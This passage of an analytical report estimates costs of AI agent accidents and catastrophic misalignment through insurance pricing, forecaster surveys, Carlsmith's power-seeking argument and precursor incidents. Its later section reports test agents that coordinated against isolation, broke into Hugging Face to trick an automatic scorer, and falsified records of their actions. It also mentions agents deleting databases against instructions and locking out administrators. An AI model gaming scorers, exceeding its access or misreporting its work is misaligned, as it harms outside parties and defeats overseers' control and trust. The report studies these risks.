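In the running example, a million accidents cost $2 billion or $11 billion a year, depending on how heavy the tail is. Insurance premiums offer an outside check on such estimates, because an insurer that underestimates its customers' losses loses money. But an analyst has to correct for the part of the premium that exceeds the expected loss, and for any losses the policy doesn't cover.

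### How a premium is built

A premium has to pay for the claims an insurer expects, its expenses and its profit. It usually also includes a charge for tail risk, since the insurer must keep money in reserve for a year when claims are far above average. Trout and colleagues suggest this formula for AI agents:

**premium = severity × probability × usage × system factor × sector factor × shared-loss factor ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

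Suppose the first three terms give an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The insurer takes off 20% for good safeguards, adds 50% because the customer is a financial firm, and adds 20% for failures that could hit many customers at once. With a 10% margin, the premium is $10,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or $16,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin must also cover them.

To estimate expected claims from a premium, an analyst needs the loss ratio, which is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Loss ratios vary widely even within one line of business. Trout and colleagues report that the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. A $16,000 premium implies expected claims of $4,800 at a loss ratio of 30% and $14,400 at 90%, so an analyst who doesn't know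 which of these ratios applies can estimate the expected loss only to within a factor of three.

Insurers sometimes price rare events well with little data. According to Trout and colleagues, early nuclear insurers, who employed engineers to inspect the plants, expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period greatly underestimated the risk, at one incident in every 20,000 years of operation.

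Trout and colleagues want insurers to examine agents in a similar way. Testers would run an agent on realistic tasks to see how often it fails, then try to make it fail as badly as possible to see how much damage it could do. The results can apply to the agent a company uses today, unlike data from old claims. But testers find only the failures they think to look for. An agent may also change several times during a one-year policy, while a reactor stays much the same for decades.

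### From an agent's log to a premium

Xu and colleagues propose a way to price agents before any claims exist. They price each task separately, based on the customer, the type of work and the agent's log, because the same action can be harmless at one firm and ruinous at another. Their worked example is a log of ten actions in which a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates, then rewrites the records in a live database without a trial run.

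Software sorts the actions into classes such as reading, writing, deleting and paying. It then scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how clearly the log would link it to a loss. The overall score is the irreversibility score multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four. Irreversibility is 0 for reading a file, 0.80 for sending an email and 1 for permanent deletion, so an action that only reads scores zero overall. In the example, the database change scores 0.621 overall, an edit to the program scores 0.081, and the other eight actions score zero.

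The next step combines these into one score for the task, R, with 60% of the weight on the average action and 40% on the worst ones. Here R is 0.290. An S-shaped curve turns it into a probability of failure:

**probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R))**

This gives 22.1%. Xu and colleagues put $29,200 at stake, so the expected loss is $6,453. The premium follows:

| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
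| Expected loss | $6,453 |
| 5% added to the expected loss | $323 |
| 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases ($18,327) | $5,498 |
| Administration | $50 |
| Total | $12,324 |

The expected loss makes up 52% of this premium, and most of the rest is the charge for tail risk. Anyone who used the premium as an estimate of the expected loss would overestimate it by nearly a factor of two.

The result also depends on how many actions count as the "worst". Xu and colleagues define them as the worst fifth, which would be two of the ten, but the worked example uses only the worst score. Averaging the worst two would reduce the probability to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

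An insurance contract reduces the payout further. Under the paper's default rules, a customer with $35,000 of assets at risk pays the first $1,750 of a loss (the deductible), and the insurer pays no more than $28,000. If the full $29,200 were lost, the insurer would pay $27,450. It would pay less if the contract made the customer share the cost or if the cause was unclear from the log.

Paying $12,324 to insure one database task makes little sense when an engineer could check it first for $80, the paper's default review cost. Xu and colleagues therefore use the same score to call for human review whenever a review would save more in expected losses than it costs.

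### Simulated losses and real logs

Xu and colleagues tested their pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. A single flat price for everyone missed the expected loss by $17,700 per task on average, while prices based on the logs missed by $569. But the simulation generated each log from the task's true probability of failure, with some noise added, so the logs were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the log-based risk score was much weaker. It rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

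The dollar amounts are assumptions too. The simulation gives a coding task a 12% chance of failure at an average cost of $24,300, or about $2,900 per task. At that rate, failures in the running example's 1 billion tasks would cost $2.9 trillion a year. These figures can help compare pricing methods but not estimate what agents' accidents cost.

The 31 public cases that Xu and colleagues used to check these amounts range from the $812 Air Canada award to $2.3 billion for a 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. The examples they describe are mostly data breaches, malware and software failures that involved no AI agent. Only two of the 31 cases concern finance, although financial tasks have by far the largest losses in the simulation. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules for labelling the logs but doesn't confirm the dollar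 values.

In the paper's analysis of 1,000 real coding logs, stepping in at 18.8% of the tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, from roughly $11,000 to $3,069. Stepping in whenever an agent used a dangerous tool meant reviewing more tasks (25.7%) and reduced that average only to $5,018.

The logs are real, but the researchers assigned a dollar loss to each one and assumed how much of it a review would prevent. Nobody tested this by stopping the agents. The result suggests that choosing what to review by expected loss could work better than blocking a list of tools. However, the 72% figure would change with the assumptions, and there is still no claims history to test them against.

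Their simulations also show how a real risk can go unpriced. With the tail charge used in the table, premiums covered the insurer's claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising the charge from 30% to 100% of the average worst-case loss increased this to 79.8%, but made cover too expensive for many buyers. Without reviews, the share of tasks worth insuring fell from 78.7% to 51.5%, even though the tasks were as risky as before.

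### When every customer claims at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms will claim each year, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. The insurer can collect slightly more than $10,000 from each firm and be fairly sure of covering its claims.

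Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use agents built on the same model. In a normal year, each expects to lose $10,000 through unrelated accidents. There is also a 1% chance that the shared model fails, in which case every firm loses $1 million that year instead. The fair premium, which covers expected claims and nothing else, is:

**99% × $10,000 + 1% × $1,000,000 = $19,900**

The insurer collects $199 million a year. In a normal year it pays out $100 million and keeps $99 million. In the bad year it owes $10 billion, about 50 times its annual premiums. Leaving aside investment income, it would need 99 normal years in a row to save enough, and there is a 63% chance that the model would fail before then.

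Insuring more firms would not help the insurer. With 100,000 firms, premiums and claims would both be ten times as large, so claims in the bad year would still be 50 times the premiums.

The insurer could instead ask investors to provide the missing $9.8 billion. If investors wanted an extra 8% a year for the risk of losing it, each firm's premium would rise by about $78,400, to roughly $98,000. Few firms would pay nearly five times their expected loss, so the insurer would probably exclude shared failures from the policy. The fair premium would then fall to $9,900, and an analyst who saw only that price would miss half of the expected loss.

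The example's assumption that one failure hits every customer equally is extreme, but agents do depend on very few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google serve over 80% of deployments. A change by one provider can reach all of its customers within days. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and withdrew the update a week later.

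Market share does not show how likely a shared failure is or how much of the market it would affect. Each provider runs several families of models, which can fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps if the main model goes offline, but not if the main model keeps running and makes wrong payments that nobody notices.

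The 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows that a shared supplier can cause this kind of loss without any AI. The faulty update reached customers in many industries at once, so insurers could not count on a quiet year in one industry to offset losses in another. Delta Air Lines alone put its cost at $500 million, a figure Xu and colleagues mark as disputed. That is ten times the largest limit on the AI policies that Trout and colleagues describe.

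### What insurers sell and exclude

Most insurance for agents' accidents comes from policies that don't mention AI. If an agent deletes a client's records, the firm using it may claim under its cyber or professional liability policy, and the insurer may have to pay even though it didn't consider agents when setting the premium. The industry calls this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026.

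A low price for silent coverage is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe. Nearly half of the Lloyd's insurance market members in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest many insurers don't know what they are covering.

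Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people. The exclusions define generative AI broadly enough to include agents, as any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. Insurers including W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia have filed their own exclusions.

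Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Insurers can still leave an approved form out of a policy, so the figure doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The researchers found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% were advertised as covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded. The researchers call 52.7% an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract terms might differ. The count also gives a new product with few customers the same weight as a standard policy that thousands of firms hold.

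Several companies now sell insurance designed for AI. According to Leung and colleagues, Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million in coverage to firms that pass an audit of their agents. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has backed guarantees of AI models' performance since 2018, and its subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026.

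A $50 million limit would be enough to pay for almost any accident described so far, including Wolf River Electric's $388,000 in documented cancellations, but not the $110 million to $210 million the company claims. A limit also applies only to losses the policy covers. Trout and colleagues say insurers currently control shared risks by combining low limits with exclusions, such as those for large outages at a model provider. Exclusions can be hard to apply because a firm without detailed logs may be unable to tell whether the model or its own settings caused a loss.

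Limits are easier to find than prices. Trout and colleagues describe the new policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, but don't quote a premium. They also cite a survey in which more than two thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for cover against generative AI risks. But the amount buyers say they would pay could be far above or below their expected loss.

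Even a published price would be hard to check without claims histories. An insurer may have settled a claim privately, but a single payment would show little about how often agents cause losses. The price would also depend on who buys the policy. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, so they left. The price then rose because the remaining customers were riskier, although no agent had become more dangerous.

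### The case that the worst losses are growing

Trout and colleagues argue that extreme losses from AI are becoming more likely, which would make agents harder to insure. They point to the progression from refund disputes to wrongful-death suits, some of which they expect to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also cite tests in which agents' capabilities have improved faster than their reliability, and Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

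Some of this evidence has little to do with routine accidents, since the lawsuits mostly concern chatbots and the main worry about Mythos is that criminals would use it. The largest loss would also grow as AI use spreads, even if the tail stayed the same, because more incidents give more chances for an extreme one. With a tail index of 1.1, the 3.77-fold rise in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's incident index would alone make the largest loss in a typical year about 3.3 times as large. The argument about capabilities is stronger, because a more capable agent will probably get access to more valuable systems, where the same mistake can cost more.

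Trout and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells agent insurance, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. They benefit if companies believe that the risk is serious and that insurers can manage it, and their report argues both points. They disclose the connection to the Underwriting Company where they compare its safety standard with rival standards. Their financial interest is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

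Leung and colleagues provide some support. They conclude that, of the problems they studied, only dependence on a few models is truly new for insurers, and they found no public product that covers the combined loss across many insurers' customers. But they rely partly on remarks by Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, so the two reports are not fully independent.

### Why private cover is expected to end near $50 billion

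Trout and colleagues expect private cover to stop at $50 billion, based on their judgement of how much insurers can risk on a single event. Even below that amount, they expect only limited cover for AI catastrophes. Insurers worldwide collect about $16 billion a year in cyber premiums, so a single $50 billion loss would equal more than three years of premiums. Trout and colleagues believe a large company could buy several billion dollars of agent cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but that would still be a small fraction of a society-wide loss.

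Insurers can withdraw from a risk suddenly. They learned from the attacks of September 2001 how much a terrorist attack could cost, and the market for terrorism cover collapsed. Major construction projects stopped and airlines grounded their planes until governments stepped in. The lack of a price for terrorism cover did not mean that the risk had fallen.

The attacks also led to a dispute over whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. Billions of dollars depended on the answer, because policies often limit the payout for each event. Agents could cause similar disputes. For example, faulty data could lead an agent to make 1,000 wrong payments of $100,000 each, under a policy that pays up to $5 million per event. The insurer would owe $5 million if a court treated the payments as one event, but could owe the full $100 million if it treated them as 1,000 events.

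For losses too large for private insurers, Trout and colleagues suggest combining several arrangements. One is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators strengthened theirs after the Three Mile Island accident, when they realised how much damage to their own plants was uninsured. They inspected one another's plants and gave discounts to the safest. Leading AI developers could do the same, but there are so few of them that their fund would grow slowly. If five developers each paid in $1 billion a year, they would need ten years to save $50 billion.

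Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors, who would lend, say, $1 billion at a high rate of interest and lose the money if a specified disaster happened. The bonds' public price would be of little use for estimating the probability of a very rare disaster. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss on the bond is $100,000 a year, while investors who wanted an extra 2% for taking the risk would receive $20 million a year. If the disaster were ten times as likely, the expected loss would rise by only $900,000, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary changes in the return investors demand.

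A government backstop would pay for losses above a set amount. This could encourage private insurers to cover losses below that amount, but it would move the largest losses to taxpayers. If the government charged nothing or too little for its guarantee, developers would have less reason to prevent a catastrophe. No arrangement can compensate anyone for human extinction, but Trout and colleagues hope that insuring smaller, related disasters would encourage precautions that also reduce that risk.

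### What a missing price means

To see how much of the expected loss insurance prices could reflect, suppose, generously, that every accident in the running example has its own policy with a $50 million limit, that private insurers cover the first $50 billion of a catastrophe, and that there are no deductibles or exclusions.

| Source of loss | Expected annual loss | Part that insurers could cover |
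|---|---|---|
| Accidents, tail index of 2 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Accidents, tail index of 1.1 | $11 billion | $7.6 billion |
| $1 trillion catastrophe, 1-in-10,000 annual chance | $100 million | $5 million |

After an analyst removed expenses and other charges, premiums would reflect almost the whole accident total with the lighter tail, but would leave out $3.4 billion a year from accidents above the limit with the heavier one. They would also leave out 95% of the expected loss from the catastrophe.

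Insurers may refuse to cover a risk because it is too large, too many customers would claim at once, or they can't estimate it. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether the danger is great or small. An analyst who entered zero for the uninsured part of the catastrophe would leave out $95 million a year in expected harm, or $950 million if the true chance were 1 in 1,000.

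## Estimating the probability of catastrophic misalignment

The running example assumes a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That probability is invented, and there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a better one. Analysts can instead estimate it by reasoning through the steps a catastrophe would need, asking forecasters, pricing written scenarios, relying on developers' judgements, or studying precursor events.

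### What a clean record shows

Suppose agents complete 1 billion tasks without a catastrophe. If every task carries the same small, independent probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a billion times. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound. For large numbers of tasks it is very close to:

**upper bound = 3 ÷ number of tasks**

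The bound is 3 catastrophes per billion tasks, which still allows an average of three a year at 1 billion tasks a year. Lowering it to one catastrophe in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe at the same volume.

The simplest estimate, the number of events divided by the years observed, does even worse. Carpenter and colleagues use it for disasters that have already happened, along with a formula for its variance, which measures the uncertainty. With no events, the estimate and its variance are both zero, as if the analyst knew for certain that there was no risk.

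The bound of 3 per billion also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. An agent that can't take over a power grid provides no evidence about whether a more capable agent would. If only 1 million of the billion tasks gave an agent the ability and access to do great harm, the bound for such tasks is 3 per million, a thousand times higher. The danger may also depend more on the model than on the task. A billion tasks by 20 models would then amount to 20 trials, and the upper bound would be a 14% chance that a new model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

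### Multiplying the steps

The best-known estimate that divides the risk into steps is in Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report concerns AI systems that seek power because it would help them achieve their goals. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

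| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
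| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all six steps gives about 5%. The first four alone give 13.5%, which is more relevant here because the running example concerns a $1 trillion loss rather than the end of human control. This figure doesn't match the example exactly, because Carlsmith's $1 trillion can be the sum of several failures and his argument leaves out misaligned systems that cause damage without seeking power.

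Carlsmith put the third step at only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless systems successfully hid them. He doubted the fourth because smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He doubted the fifth because $1 trillion in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from a permanent loss of human power.

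Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can distort an estimate even if each number looks sensible. Six steps at 90% each give 53%. If the analyst splits each step in two and assigns 90% to every part, the answer falls to 28%, although the argument hasn't changed. People may also set the later probabilities too low because they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. And a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps. Carlsmith discusses all three problems and calls his figure a lower bound because of the last one.

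As a partial check, he reduced the argument to three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits this is weak support because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides the argument differently. One of its preconditions is that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Adding this as a seventh step would lower the total, unless another number were raised to compensate.

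The estimate is also unstable. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% with optimistic values for the six steps to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and he wrote that his central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Some critics doubt that AI systems would seek power at all. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading mathematical attempts to prove this tendency face five challenges. One objection is that although more power would help almost any agent get what it wants, it doesn't follow that the agent will try to take power from everyone else. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a theorem, so flaws in the proofs wouldn't refute it, but they would remove one reason to find its third and fourth steps likely. Halving the probability of the third step to 20% would give 6.8% for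 the $1 trillion loss and 2.6% for existential catastrophe.

Newer evidence can instead raise the estimates. An analyst who regards the first two steps as certain and leaves the rest unchanged would get 26% and 10%. The steps are most useful for this kind of adjustment, because people who disagree can identify the step they disagree about.

### Asking forecasters

Surveys collect many people's judgements, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using different versions of a question about extinction. The median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but 10% when the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The gap suggests that many respondents had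 no settled estimate and reacted to the wording.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the gap between the two groups barely narrowed.

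Neither group's estimates are clearly more reliable. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years. Experts know more about the technology, but many people enter the field because they already worry about it. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about himself, since the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for concern.

Both surveys also asked about a different event from the one this comparison needs. Their questions cover cases where people deliberately use AI to kill, which are not misalignment, and exclude a $1 trillion loss that kills few people. Neither survey reflects how agents behaved in 2026.

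Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide loss of control over AI into three degrees, which shows how much the definition of the event matters. "Deviation" is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control ends in extinction. A $1 trillion catastrophe could be bounded, while the extinction surveys cover only the strict kind. Stix and colleagues also count ordinary malfunctions as a possible cause, so the probability of loss of control would be too high as an estimate for misalignment alone.

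They give no probabilities, but argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Even if that is right, the risk in any one year could still be low. For example, a constant 0.1% annual chance adds up to 63% over 1,000 years.

### Pricing written scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", which combines storytelling with insurance. They model it on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. One scenario, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

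For AI, one team would write an equally detailed catastrophe scenario. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would add the result to its running total, publish it, and commission the next scenario. Suppose underwriters put the annual chance of AI agents seizing a power grid at 1 in 50,000, of agents disabling a payment system at 1 in 40,000, and of agents corrupting hospital records nationwide at 1 in 200,000. If the scenarios don't overlap, the total annual chance is 1 in 20,000, which excludes any catastrophe that nobody has written a scenario for.

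Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to prevent a frightening story from raising the underwriters' estimate of its probability. They can read about the end of the world and still judge it close to impossible. This is a sensible precaution, but the Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers there mainly estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off. They can do this because they know what buildings cost, but they have no comparable knowledge of how likely agents are to seize a grid.

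The proposal has no check against reality either. Carpenter and colleagues model the underwriters' errors about losses as random and averaging zero, so adding scenarios brings the average closer to the truth. But if the underwriters share a mistaken belief about AI, adding scenarios will make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error. The scenario writers may also favour events that resemble past disasters or suit a dramatic story.

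Unlike radioactive caesium, misaligned agents might avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose one that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret from AI systems, although this would make it harder for experts to correct one another. Their paper describes a procedure but gives no probability of its own.

### Relying on developers

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model release that describes the model's test results and the company's view of its risks. These judgements draw on evidence that outsiders seldom see, but they tend to be expressed in words rather than numbers. For example, in a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage their users or developers, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

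An analyst can't calculate expected loss from a probability described only as "very low." For a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm, one reader might take the phrase to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 1 million, which makes the expected loss either $1 billion or $1 million. Carlsmith gave numbers partly because phrases like "significant risk" make it hard to tell whether two people disagree. A risk rating for one model also leaves out other companies' models and any released later in the year.

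Developers have an interest in finding their own products safe enough to sell, and they may not know what their agents are doing. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack lasting several days in July 2026 without being detected. A developer's judgement is therefore most useful when it includes a numerical estimate and the evidence behind it, and when outsiders have enough access to check both.

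### From fifty years to one

Most of these estimates cover decades, while the running example needs a probability for one year. If the annual chance, or hazard, never changes, the conversion is:

**annual probability = 1 − (1 − long-run probability)^(1 ÷ number of years)**

A 5% chance over 50 years is equivalent to about 0.1% a year, or 1 in 975. The table applies the formula to the estimates above, counting from the year each was made.

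| Estimate | Event | Long-run probability | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, first four steps | Over $1 trillion of damage | 13.5% by 2070 | 1 in 340 |
| Carlsmith, all six steps | Existential catastrophe | 5% by 2070 | 1 in 960 |
| AI experts in the tournament | A tenth of humanity killed | 12% by 2100 | 1 in 610 |
| Superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed | 2.13% by 2100 | 1 in 3,600 |
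| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |

The hazard probably changes over time. It was close to zero when no AI system could cause a catastrophe, and it should rise as agents become more capable and control more of the economy. If it doubled every decade, a 5% total over 50 years would mean about 1 in 6,000 a year in the first decade and 1 in 380 a year in the last. If all the risk fell within a single decade, it would be about 1 in 200 a year during that decade.

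Catastrophes may also cluster. Carpenter and colleagues model a constant hazard but acknowledge that real attacks often come in quick succession, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness.

Years without a catastrophe can also lower the estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents are dangerous, with a 2% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that they are harmless. The probability of a catastrophe in the first year is 0.2%. After 50 years without one, using the same kind of agent, the chance that the agents are dangerous would have fallen to about 4%, and the annual probability of a catastrophe to 0.08%. But developers replace their models far too often for anyone to observe the same kind of agent for that long.

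### The intrusions of 2026

Precursor events are the only one of these substitutes based on what agents have actually done. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the attack a turning point.

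Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported at first that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents instead mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

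Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. It didn't, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These cases were small tests, and the aim was to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to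 deceive people.

The records show that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, so they had not simply misread their instructions. This was misalignment in which many agents shared an unintended goal and pursued it together, exceeding the limits on their access.

A catastrophe would need much more than this. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and the findings contain no evidence of a lasting wish for power. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period Wijk and colleagues studied, and their activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something much worse under other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI agreed the scope with the researchers and could remove confidential details from the report.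 The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the enormous volume of transcripts.

People who blame the test have a reasonable case. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, some tasks were impossible, and the agents shared software not designed to keep its users apart. Agents that prepare invoices face none of these conditions. The main model was also an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

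The faulty test gave the agents the opportunity to attack outsiders, but it doesn't fully explain why they took it. Ordinary work also includes impossible requests and badly set permissions, and a safe agent would report the problem and stop. The faults are a good reason not to assume that agents in normal use would attack outsiders equally often, but what the agents did when they had the chance is still relevant evidence.

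In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026), who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worries most about the agents' cooperation and fears that AI systems coordinate better than people and act much faster. Wijk and colleagues' findings partly support this fear, since the group of agents reached several goals that a single agent probably could not have. Wijk and colleagues also found duplicated work and conflicts, and could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

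Anthropic's agents attacked outside websites too, so the problem is not confined to one developer. An analyst could use such events to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in two parts:

**annual probability = precursor events a year × chance that one grows into a catastrophe**

If two serious intrusions happen a year and 1 in 5,000 would grow into a catastrophe, the annual probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 2,500. Both inputs are invented. Analysts could estimate the first by counting intrusions, but a count of two in one year is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 a year, even if no intrusions were missed. The second would still be a judgement, because no intrusion has ever grown into a catastrophe.

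A precursor can also change the risk of catastrophe by prompting people to respond. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Carlsmith's estimate already assumed that people would respond to some warnings. The attack raises the estimated probability that capable agents will pursue unintended goals, but the probability of a catastrophe could still fall if developers respond well.

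### The case against giving a number

Sceptics argue that these probabilities carry no information. They say that nobody can check the estimates against past catastrophes, that forecasters have no track record on such events, and that the answer changes with the wording of the question or the forecaster's mood. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that a probability needs a defined set of possible outcomes, and that nobody can list them all for advanced AI. On this view, an estimate of 5% only expresses worry, though the number makes it look like a measurement.

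Much of this is correct. The annual equivalents in the table range from 1 in 340 to 1 in 20,000 and cover different events, and none is precise enough to report with a decimal point.

Carlsmith replies that people's actions express bets about the future even if they refuse to make forecasts. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. On expected loss alone, it is worth buying if the chance without it is above 1 in 10,000 a year. A government that declines to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. If it accepts the other numbers and doesn't buy, it is acting as though the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

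The reply shows that a decision-maker can't avoid taking a position, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate. A government might also refuse the safeguard because it doubts the safeguard would work. The sceptics' objection is strongest against a single figure and weaker against a range, because a decision-maker can at least check whether the decision would change between the two ends of the range.

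Forecasters could also build a track record on smaller events, where the results would be known within months. For example, they could estimate how many developers will disclose an intrusion by their own agents next year, or whether agents will falsify records outside a test. Repeated failures would be a reason to give a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe less weight, although good forecasts of smaller events would not prove that someone can forecast a catastrophe.

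### Three probabilities for the running example

The running example now uses three illustrative annual probabilities, which are 1 in 100,000, the original 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 300. The lowest is for readers who find the arguments for power-seeking unconvincing, and the highest is slightly above the annual equivalent of Carlsmith's combined probability for his first four steps. For a $1 trillion loss, the expected annual losses are $10 million, $100 million and $3.3 billion, respectively.

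## Estimating how much a catastrophe would cost

The expected losses of $10 million, $100 million and $3.3 billion a year all assume that a catastrophe costs $1 trillion. The cost could be a small fraction of that or thousands of times more. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, one as costly as the September 2001 attacks would add $15 million a year to expected losses, and one as costly as the COVID-19 pandemic would add $2 billion.

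A probability is useful only together with the outcome it refers to. An analyst who multiplied Carlsmith's 13.5% chance of over $1 trillion of damage by the harm from human extinction would be assuming that every disaster that large causes extinction.

### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix and colleagues developed their three degrees of lost control by searching 130 publications for scenarios. They found 40, but only 12 were detailed enough for a cost estimate. They rated each scenario on severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun).

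| Degree | Estimated cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below $1.4 billion | A coding agent deletes a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded | From $1.4 billion to just short of extinction | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline |
| Strict | About $550 trillion | Humanity dies out |

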